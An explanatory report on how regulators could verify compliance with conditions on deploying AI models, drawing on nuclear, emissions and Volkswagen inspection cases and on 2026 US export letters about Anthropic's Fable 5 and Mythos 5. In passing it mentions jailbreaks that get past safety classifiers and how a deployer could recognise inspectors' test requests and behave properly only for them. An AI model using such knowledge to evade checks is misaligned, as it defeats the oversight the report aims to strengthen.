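# Checking compliance with conditions on the deployment of AI models

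## What a condition on deployment is and what it takes to confirm one

A conditional approval is permission to deploy an AI model that lasts only while the company deploying it meets stated conditions. A regulator might limit the release to certain users, forbid customers to retrain the model, require the company to block some of the model's abilities, or have it release the model in stages. The permission can be a formal licence or a letter from a minister. The hard part is checking whether the company is meeting the conditions once the model serves millions of people.

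In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a deployment licence for the riskiest models, which a regulator would grant and then keep in force only if the company demonstrated that it met a set of safety standards. They pointed out that deployment with safeguards lies between unrestricted release and no release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a step before the licence is granted, when a regulator unconvinced by the test results could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Keeping the licence is the demanding part, because a test before release examines the model only once, and the company must go on meeting the condition every day afterwards while it changes the software around the model. Inspectors similarly check a nuclear reactor against its operating licence for as long as the plant runs.

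Four kinds of condition cover most of what governments and companies have tried or proposed.

Limited user tiers restrict who may use a model. On 26 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). Two weeks earlier, an export-control order had led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. More than 100 companies and institutions gained access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions*. Licensing restrictions stayed in place for companies not on the approved list.

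Withheld fine-tuning means that no customer may train the finished model further on new examples. This training can change a model's behaviour and remove its safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it.

A capability-restricted version is a release in which the developer has removed or blocked some of the model's abilities. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with safeguards that keep it from answering questions about much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

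In a staged rollout, the company releases the model to successively larger groups, and each step depends on the results of the last. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve preview customers one by one and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. Companies also stage releases for their own reasons. Anthropic phased Fable 5 into its subscription plans because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity, and no regulator had an interest in that timetable.

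All four conditions depend on an arrangement that Shevlane (2022) described in *Structured Access*, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example. The developer keeps the model on servers it controls and gives users access to it there, so it can sort them into tiers, monitor what they do, change the rules and withdraw an ability. Users never hold a copy, so they can train the safeguards away only through whatever service the developer offers. Once a developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, anyone can copy, run and retrain the model without the developer seeing it. The only condition that survives is a restriction built into the weights themselves, which lasts until someone fine-tunes it out.

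### One request, from the account to the weights and back

The served model that users reach consists of the weights and the software, instructions, filters and routing around them. Each condition governs a different part of it. Fable 5 is a convenient example because Anthropic has published a good deal about how it handles a request.

Each request comes from an account, and the account's tier determines which models it can request. Any customer can request Fable 5, but only parties approved by Anthropic can request Mythos 5. The request then goes to an endpoint, an address at which the model can be reached. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists its own apps, its own programming interface, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not run the cloud endpoints alone, so when the export-control order arrived, it had to ask Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, to revoke access on AWS's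 side, as InfoQ (2026) reported.

Next, software adds instructions around the user's words. These may come from the developer or from a business that has built a product on the model. Shevlane gives an early example in which an application inserts each question into a template showing a chatbot that declines to answer anything but mathematics questions, in the hope that the model will follow the pattern. This is about the weakest way to withhold an ability, because the model may not follow the pattern and any business with direct access can write a different template.

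Safety classifiers, which come next, are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block or redirect some of them. On Fable 5 they run on every request and also review anything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If a classifier flags a request, the next step is routing. By default, the apps send the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity when that page was written. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up their own fallback.

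The weights produce an answer only after that, and a classifier can still stop it partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a record returned with the response, which names the model that answered, gives a category for any refusal (such as "cyber" or "bio"), and lists every model that attempted the request. After one fallback, later turns of the conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those turns carry no marker of a handoff, but the list of attempts still shows which model served them. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model.

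An inspector has to ask Fable 5 about the restricted subjects to see the restriction. Confirming the weights would not distinguish it from Mythos 5, because the two models have the same weights and the difference is in classifiers that Mythos 5 does not include. Ordinary questions would not distinguish them either. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and the company says Fable 5 performs effectively as Mythos 5 does in those sessions.

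The model name on an endpoint also does not show which filters are in place. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and interface on 6 August 2026, with the cloud platforms "to follow". For some period, then, customers requesting the same model under the same name got different filters depending on which platform they used.

| Condition | Part of the served model it governs | Who holds the record |
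|---|---|---|
| Limited user tiers | Accounts and the endpoints that admit them | The developer and each cloud partner, for their own customers; the customer, for its own staff |
| Withheld fine-tuning | The weights, and any service that can train them | The developer, and any cloud partner that runs training jobs |
| Capability-restricted version | Classifiers and routing, sometimes the weights | The developer; for stored requests and answers, possibly a cloud partner or the customer |
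| Staged rollout | The number and class of accounts over time | The developer and cloud partners, as dated account lists; the regulator, for the steps it has approved |

The condition in the fine-tuning row, "No customer can fine-tune this model", is harder to confirm than the others because it is a claim that something is not happening, and a log of training jobs can't rule out jobs that nobody logged.

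Stored traffic, meaning the requests and answers, is the richest record for checking a capability restriction, and how much of it exists depends on commercial terms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, on its own platforms and its partners'. For models without such a requirement, AWS customers can choose a mode in which AWS writes nothing to durable storage and shares nothing with the model's developer. A customer who kept that setting and called a model that requires retention would get an error. For most OpenAI models on AWS, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes keeping only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. That record is much less useful to an inspector because it leaves out the requests the classifier missed, which are the ones of most interest.

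Since September 2026, Anthropic has allowed some organisations to use Fable with no data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Monitoring data can now stay inside the customer's cloud account. There are decent privacy reasons for this, but it means that no single party holds a full record of what the model did.

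### Whether a condition is kept, whether it is enough, and whether anyone can prove it

People who ask whether a deployment "complies" may want to know whether the company is keeping the condition, whether keeping it makes the deployment safe, or whether anyone could prove either to an outsider. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

Suppose the condition on Fable 5 were that the cybersecurity classifiers run on every request. Anthropic could comply fully, and a skilled attacker might still find wording that gets past them. Anthropic reported that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method for defeating the safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and conceded that completely preventing universal jailbreaks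 is probably impossible. These findings are about how well the safeguards resist attack and don't show whether the classifiers ran on every request. A company might also break its condition without endangering anyone, for example by letting an unapproved but harmless firm into a restricted tier.

The two questions also call for different evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-deployment data into data on how a model is integrated and used, data on use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. An inspector checking a condition relies mostly on usage data and the system's settings. Incident data are evidence about safety, but several months without a reported incident are poor evidence that a company has kept its promises.

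Proving to an outsider that a condition has been met is harder still. In Fable 5's first days on the market, even professional testers could not readily tell whether a Mythos-class model or a lesser one was answering under the Fable name, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's response fields name the model, but Anthropic's own software writes them, so they help a customer who trusts the company but do little for a regulator, who must allow for the possibility that it is wrong or lying. Outsiders have a similar problem checking the government's statements. Lutnick wrote in his letter, as Gold quotes him, that he had determined "appropriate safeguards" to be in place, but The Indian Express found it unclear what those safeguards were.

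In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. This readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the pattern is plausible because companies built most of these tools to police their customers. A regulator has to police the company as well, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that this may require powers to demand information, investigate on site and require audits.

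### How good a check is

Four quantities describe how well a check on a condition works: the size of breach it can find, the probability that it finds one, how long it takes to do so, and the rate of false alarms.

The size of breach comes first because only a complete check can rule out every breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says its methods should be able to confirm a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data but not necessarily one covering 100%, since a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. The detection probability is the chance that the check finds a breach of the stated size. The delay is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery. The false-alarm rate is how often the check reports a breach where there is none. A claim that a company "passed inspection" tells readers little unless it comes with all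 four figures.

Random sampling ties the first two together. Suppose a share p of all cases is in breach, where a case might be an account, a request or a server. One check on a randomly chosen case misses the breach with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To make that at least 95%, the inspector needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

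If 1 case in 100 is in breach, the rule gives 300 checks (the exact figure is 299). If 1 in 10,000 is, it gives 30,000 (exactly 29,956). An inspector who makes only 300 checks when 1 case in 10,000 is in breach has about a 3% chance of finding one. If 300 checks find no breach, there may still be some, and the inspector can conclude only that the checks would very probably have found one if the share were 1% or more.

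The number of checks needed depends on how rare forbidden accounts are, and hardly at all on the total number of users. If the same share of accounts is forbidden, three hundred random checks are about as likely to find one among a hundred million accounts as among a million. To have a 95% chance of finding a single forbidden account among a million, an inspector drawing accounts at random without repeats would have to check 950,000 of them, and might as well search the whole list by computer.

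The choice of case can matter as much as the number of checks. If a model has 100 approved firms and one unapproved firm as users, and the unapproved firm sends 1 in 10,000 of the requests, an inspector would have to sample about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding it. An inspector with the account list could read all 101 names in a morning.

Real checks also miss some breaches and raise false alarms. If each check recognises a breach only half the time, an inspector needs twice as many checks, or 600 in the easier case. False alarms are a bigger problem when breaches are rare. If breaches occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 30,000 checks should find about three. If 1 check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, there will also be about 30 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate all 33 results. At 1,000 a day, the 30,000 checks take a month, and by then a company that deletes traffic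 after 30 days has begun to erase the evidence for the earliest finds.

This arithmetic assumes that the company treats checked cases like any others, so it fails if the company can tell which cases are checks. A test account with a government billing address, or prompts copied from a published test set, would reveal the inspector. If the company recognises nine checks in ten and behaves properly for those, the inspector needs ten times as many, 3,000 instead of 300. If it recognises all of them, no number of checks will detect a violation. The inspector can avoid this problem by sampling from stored traffic, because real customers sent those requests before anyone chose which to examine. This works only if somebody stored the traffic and the company could not edit it before the inspector drew the sample.

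## How inspectors check licence conditions at physical plants

Regulators of nuclear reactors, factories and power stations have worked on these problems for decades, and researchers have measured whether their inspections are effective. This section starts with nuclear regulators because they have built the most thorough system of checks.

### A nuclear plant, from the written limit to the hold point

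An American reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which turn the general duty to run the plant safely into checkable limits. A typical entry lists a piece of equipment that must work, how often the operator must test it, and what the operator must do within a set time if it fails. Under the standard specifications for one common type of reactor, the operator tests each emergency diesel generator about once a month by starting it. If a generator breaks down, the operator must restore it within 72 hours or begin shutting down the reactor. If an inspector finds the reactor running with a generator that the log shows failed four days ago and is still broken, the operator has breached the licence, and the inspector does not need to argue about how dangerous the failure was.

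Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes its conditions more generally. It attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. The conditions cover design, construction, operation and decommissioning, and require the company to make adequate arrangements for complying, so the company writes much of the detail itself. This suits very different kinds of site, but an inspector has to judge whether the arrangements are adequate before checking whether the company follows them. Judging adequacy is probably easier in a small industry. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* counts nine operating reactors and three companies holding licences for the country's nuclear installations.

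The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They work at the site daily, where they watch the control room, walk around the equipment and read the logs. Federal rules give them immediate access to the plant and forbid the operator's staff to tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The ban on warnings makes it harder for a company to behave well only when it knows it is being checked. Staff can still change their behaviour when they see an inspector, but they can't prepare in advance.

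Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also carry out planned inspections, and the NRC inspection manual sets their frequency, from every quarter to once every few years. Every plant gets the same baseline programme under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has run since 2000. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the programme at about 2,000 hours of direct inspection a year for a typical site with two reactors, and proposes cutting it by 38%. The current total is roughly one person's working year, shared between the residents and the visiting specialists.

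| Area of inspection | Hours per site per year before the cut | Staff proposal, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, the operator's own problem-finding, and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan with changes on 25 March 2026, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop, and required the main engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, as the staff had proposed. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, estimate that the first change adds 35 hours a year and the second removes about 117.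 If nothing else changed, the new total is about 1,163 hours, or 42% below the old one, although NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives 38%. Engineering inspection falls the most, from 280 hours a year to about 58.

The staff proposed lowering the minimum number of fire-protection samples from 16 to 12. If 1 fire area in 10 had a defect and inspectors picked areas at random, this would reduce their chance of finding at least one defect from about 81% to about 72%. Real inspectors do better than this because they choose the areas where a fire would do the most harm.

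Between inspections, the NRC relies on performance indicators, which operators calculate and report every quarter. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns (scrams) per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. A reactor with more than three loses its green rating and gets extra attention. Indicators are cheap and require little judgement, but the operator supplies the numbers. The NRC has had a separate procedure for verifying them, which found few errors, mostly in how operators validated and reported the data. The NRC is now making this verification part of other inspections.

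When inspectors find a fault, they first decide whether it is more than minor. If it is, they grade it green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of safety importance, and the grade determines how much extra inspection the plant gets. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme were in the top performance category for 2025. The other five were in the second category, with one or two items of low safety significance to resolve.

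Grading keeps a mislabelled valve from counting as much as a failed pump. It also makes the number of findings a poor measure of plant performance, because the number depends on which faults inspectors class as minor. NRC regions used to differ widely in how many green findings they recorded, and the gap narrowed after the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training. Under the 2026 changes, a fault must have had some actual impact to count as more than minor, so one that could only threaten the plant's stability later will count as minor. The operator must still fix it, but the public reports will contain fewer findings even if the plants themselves don't change.

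Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how operators deal with their own problems. Twelve were serious enough to be rated white, and the large team that came every two years identified none of them. That team visits for only a couple of weeks, and the plant expects it. NRC staff concluded that resident and regional inspectors are more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and when following up particular issues.

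A hold point differs from all of these because the operator has to stop and ask for permission. ONR has six powers under its licence conditions (to specify, approve, consent, direct, agree and notify), and it can use some of them to tell a company not to continue an activity until ONR gives written consent. British reactors normally have a hold point after every periodic shutdown, when the operator needs ONR's consent to start up again. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook*, ONR can later revise or withdraw a consent. The inspector does not have to discover a breach, because the company must produce the evidence before it can restart the reactor. This works partly because nobody can restart a large reactor in secret.

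The American cuts have started an argument about how much inspection plants need. NRC staff pointed out that events that could have led towards an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, that there have been about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, and that the average number of findings graded above green each year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. They concluded that better performance justifies lighter inspection. But plants achieved this record under heavy inspection, and it would look the same whether operators no longer need watching or the inspection produced the good results. The staff admitted that they could not work out exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

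They also acknowledged that without large teams examining a plant's design, inspectors may miss hidden faults, and that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of trouble. One NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety. Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the commission, recalled the "self-inspections" that overlooked problems before the Fukushima accident in Japan. In America too, some checks are moving towards the operator. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028, after which operators will lead the drills and the NRC will observe. The agency also has fewer experienced people to send. FedScoop's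 *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

The commission has asked for a review by December 2028 and can restore inspection hours if safety performance declines significantly. This safeguard depends on the commission noticing a decline, which is one purpose of inspection.

### Chimneys, stack tests and the operator's own reports

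Nuclear inspectors mostly look at equipment and procedures, but air-pollution regulators can measure emissions directly. At large American power stations, an instrument in the chimney takes a reading at least every 15 minutes, and the operator reports hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each quarter. Because the operator owns the instrument, the rules require checks on its accuracy. It must measure a gas of known concentration every day, and once or twice a year testers compare its readings with those from separate instruments run beside it.

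Operators could use broken monitors to hide emissions, so the EPA requires them to fill gaps in the data with substitute values. These values rise as the monitor's record of availability gets worse, until the operator must report the most that the plant could possibly emit. A company that switches off its monitor to hide high emissions can therefore end up reporting more than it emitted.

Many smaller sources and less common pollutants have no continuous monitor. For these, a contractor takes samples from the chimney during a periodic stack test, often over three runs of about an hour each. The operator usually knows the date and can have the plant running well. The test therefore shows that the plant can meet its limit, but is weaker evidence that it does so on an ordinary day. Who hires the contractor also matters, as an experiment on who pays environmental auditors has shown.

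Between inspections, the regulator relies on the operator's own reports. Holders of major American air permits report departures from the permit conditions at least every six months, and a responsible official certifies compliance every year. The regulator can't check most of what these reports contain. They work, as far as they do, because a named person signs them and commits an offence by knowingly signing a false one.

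Outdoor air monitors measure the air over a town, and some appear to be shut down strategically, so missing readings deserve suspicion. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 of them across the United States for such shutdowns and found clusters of suspect monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Continuous data can also improve other inspections. According to *Informed Enforcement*, when China introduced real-time outdoor monitors, officials took more action against local firms and targeted it better, and total pollution fell.

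### Whether inspection changes what companies do

An inspection programme can find many faults and still have little effect. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones, which is difficult when regulators send inspectors to the worst sites first.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying a California programme that chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

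The design is a little weaker than "randomized" suggests. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that the researchers did not have the list from which the programme drew its names, so they had to build the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. The reviewers rated the causal evidence as moderate, although they noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

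Injuries were measured by workers' compensation claims, which could have fallen because inspected firms discouraged people from claiming. However, the estimated falls of 26% in costs and 9.4% in claims imply that the average claim cost about 18% less. If firms had discouraged claims for small injuries, the more expensive claims would have remained and the average would have risen. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the confidence intervals are so wide.

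A larger experiment in India was less encouraging. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

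The researchers then built a model of how the regulator picks its targets, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while plants it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten visits. In simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The threefold figure comes from the model, so it is less certain than the experiment's finding that extra random visits achieved little. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about who was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

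The two results can be reconciled because they come from different comparisons. The Californian study compared a visit with no visit, in industries already known for injuries. In Gujarat, the random visits were added to a programme that already sent inspectors to the worst plants, so most of the extra visits went to plants with less to correct. Inspectors should still choose cases at random when they want to estimate how common breaches are, because the sampling formula works only then, but they should follow the clues when they want to stop the worst breaches. A regulator with a limited budget needs some of both, and should not use the results of its targeted visits to estimate how often companies generally break the rules.

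The timing of checks matters as well as their targeting. For many years, a large share of American monitors for particulate pollution (fine dust and soot in the air) ran only one day in six, on dates that the EPA published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using 13 years of satellite observations, which measure how much particles in the air dim sunlight, even when the ground monitors are off. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% in counties whose recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero in the same counties after a spell of good air.

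The satellite took a single snapshot at about 10:30 in the morning, over squares ten kilometres wide, so any one reading is crude. But hardly anything in nature follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain by weather or the working week. The gap disappeared where monitors ran every day and where officials had retired a monitor. Local governments, which face penalties when their county fails air-quality standards, seem to have contributed to the gap. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a day when the monitors were running.

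Random dates would have prevented much of this, but the EPA had avoided them because of the administrative cost. Daily monitoring would also have closed the gap. Zou cites EPA figures from 1993 that put the cost of a site at roughly $21,000 a year on the one-in-six schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring. The 300 or so extra days cost about $65 each, because most of the $21,000 paid for having a monitor there at all.

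### A car that behaved differently under test

Polluters who know when they will be tested can prepare for it, and Volkswagen built cars that did so automatically. Regulators approved new car models largely by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, software in the company's diesel cars detected tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars ran their full emissions controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

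Road testing exposed this. More laboratory tests would not have, because the car would have passed every one. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in real American driving. The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through cities, along motorways and up hills. In their report of May 2014, Thompson and colleagues found that two Volkswagens that had met the American limit on the rollers exceeded it on the road, one emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. A third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

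On-road measurements are noisier than laboratory ones because traffic, hills and weather affect them. This noise hardly mattered when the cars exceeded the limit fifteenfold. If they had been only 20% over, the same equipment might well have left it unclear whether the cars or the driving conditions caused the excess.

The measurements also did not prove that anybody had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update at the end of 2014. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The regulators then refused to approve the company's diesel models for 2016, which worked much like a hold point and led Volkswagen to admit the deception in September 2015, about sixteen months after the university's report. The cheating software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

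### How a served model compares with a plant

The methods that work on reactors and chimneys depend on facts about reactors and chimneys, and a served model differs on nearly every one.

| | Nuclear plant or factory | Served model | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | One fenced site with a few gates | Many endpoints, some of them on cloud partners' platforms | Plant |
| Speed of change | Days to years for most changes to equipment | Minutes for a change to filters, instructions or routing | Plant |
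| Number of copies | One or a few reactors at a known address | Many copies of the weights across several data centres | Plant, unless all the copies share one verified configuration |
| Physical traces | Heat, radiation, smoke and worn parts | Electricity use, which does not show which filters are running | Plant |
| Completeness of records | Readings from selected instruments, and written logs | Potentially every request and answer, with its time and the model that served it | Model, if somebody keeps the records |
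| Cost of one more test | An inspector's time, and often a journey | Usually cents, from anywhere | Model, if the company cannot recognise the test |

Ordinary inspection works less well for AI models than for physical plants mainly because models can change so quickly. A nuclear inspector who examines a pump on Monday also learns about its condition on Tuesday, because pumps don't change overnight and replacing one takes a crew and paperwork. A developer can change a model's classifier overnight, so an inspector can apply a test result to the following week only with a separate reason to believe that nothing changed.

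The low cost of testing makes up for some of this. Suppose a company switched off a required filter for one hour a week, or 1 hour in 168. By the rule from the sampling arithmetic, an inspector would need about 500 tests at random times to have a 95% chance of sending at least one during that hour. Nobody could visit a reactor 500 times in a week, but a computer can send a model that many requests, one every 20 minutes on average, for $50 at ten cents each. The example assumes that one request is enough to reveal whether the filter is on, and that the company does not recognise the tests. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test from a few sensor readings, and a company that runs a model has far more information it could use to recognise a test.

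The many entrances are a disadvantage for inspectors, but software can also be copied exactly. Two reactors of the same design wear differently, so an inspector has to look at both, whereas two copies of the same weights are identical. If a regulator could confirm that every server runs one approved configuration, examining one would be enough. Without that confirmation, more copies mean more work for inspectors, as they would have while Fable 5's biology classifier differed between platforms.

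It is harder to find an AI equivalent for physical traces such as pollution, which anyone can sample once it is released. Zou could check the ground monitors against satellite data, and the West Virginia researchers could measure exhaust without Volkswagen's help. A model's answers go to the customer who asked for them. An outsider can buy an account and see the answers to their own requests, but to check everyone else's, the regulator depends on records held by the company, a cloud partner or a customer.

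Those records could be better than any a factory produces. A stack monitor measures a few gases, while a complete log of a model's traffic would contain every prompt and response. An inspector could re-examine any day's traffic with a better test, which is impossible with smoke that has already dispersed. But nobody may hold a complete log, as with the customers who can use Fable without data retention. A regulator could borrow the EPA's rule for broken monitors and count any hour without a log as an hour in breach. That would give the company a reason to keep logging, though the regulator would have to accept other proof for customers with a good claim to privacy.

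## Writing a condition that can be checked

A complete log is useful to an inspector only if the condition specifies what the log should show. Compliance with the American rule on diesel generators is easy to check because the rule specifies a machine, a test and a deadline. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department set terms for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in three letters over 18 days. The wording changed each time, making compliance easier or harder to check.

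### Three letters in eighteen days

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from both. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access, and that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared China or Russia could put the models to military use. Anthropic replied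 that weaker models could do what the researchers had demonstrated.

The order named two products and excluded a class of people, but an AI company normally can't tell who belongs to that class because it has no record of its users' nationality. An account comes with an email address, a payment card and an internet address, none of which establishes nationality. The order also controlled exports to anywhere outside the United States, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports, and a company can roughly locate a user from an internet address. But it can't use that address to distinguish a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, whom the order excluded, from an American at the next desk.

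Business customers make this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also come from internal tools, autonomous agents and software that chooses a model automatically. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 through a sales tool without knowing it, and Anthropic would see only the employer's account.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. With a few months' notice, it could perhaps have collected identity documents, as banks do, although its business customers would have had to do the same for their staff. The shutdown was far easier to check than compliance with the order itself, because anyone with an account could send a request and see whether Fable 5 responded. But the shutdown also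 cut off Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover, from a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lawyers also disagreed about what the order controlled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also found that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights. The question also matters to an inspector, who needs to know where the files are and who can copy them if the condition covers the weights, but needs the records of every account if it covers access.

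Lutnick's letter of 26 June replaced the condition based on nationality with a list of approved organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to the foreigners those organisations employ, or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter. This condition is much easier to check, because a company knows which organisation holds each account. The published quotations do not show whether the list also covers an approved organisation's contractors and subsidiaries. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so an inspector would need to know which organisations were listed on the day of each request.

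On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some websites say that it had already returned on 18 June with nationality checks, but a letter that four members of Congress sent to Lutnick that day refers to the model's "continued unavailability".

### What would show that Anthropic had broken its commitments

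Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the controls. According to Frenkel and Swanson, New York Times reporters who saw his letter, Anthropic committed to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate" his decision if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed. The approval was therefore still conditional, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

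Outsiders can't be sure how the commitment on security risks is worded. Frenkel and Swanson use "detecting", but Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote a pledge to "proactively deter and address" the risks. Detection leaves alerts and dated reports that an inspector can read, but successful deterrence leaves no record because nobody attacks.

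If the word is "detect", Anthropic would break the commitment by missing a risk it should have found, or by finding one and doing nothing. Only the second would leave clear evidence, such as a dated report of a jailbreak with no response. But the reported wording sets neither a deadline for a response nor a level of severity that requires one. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and does not try to block all low-risk cybersecurity work, so an unfixed flaw would not by itself be a breach.

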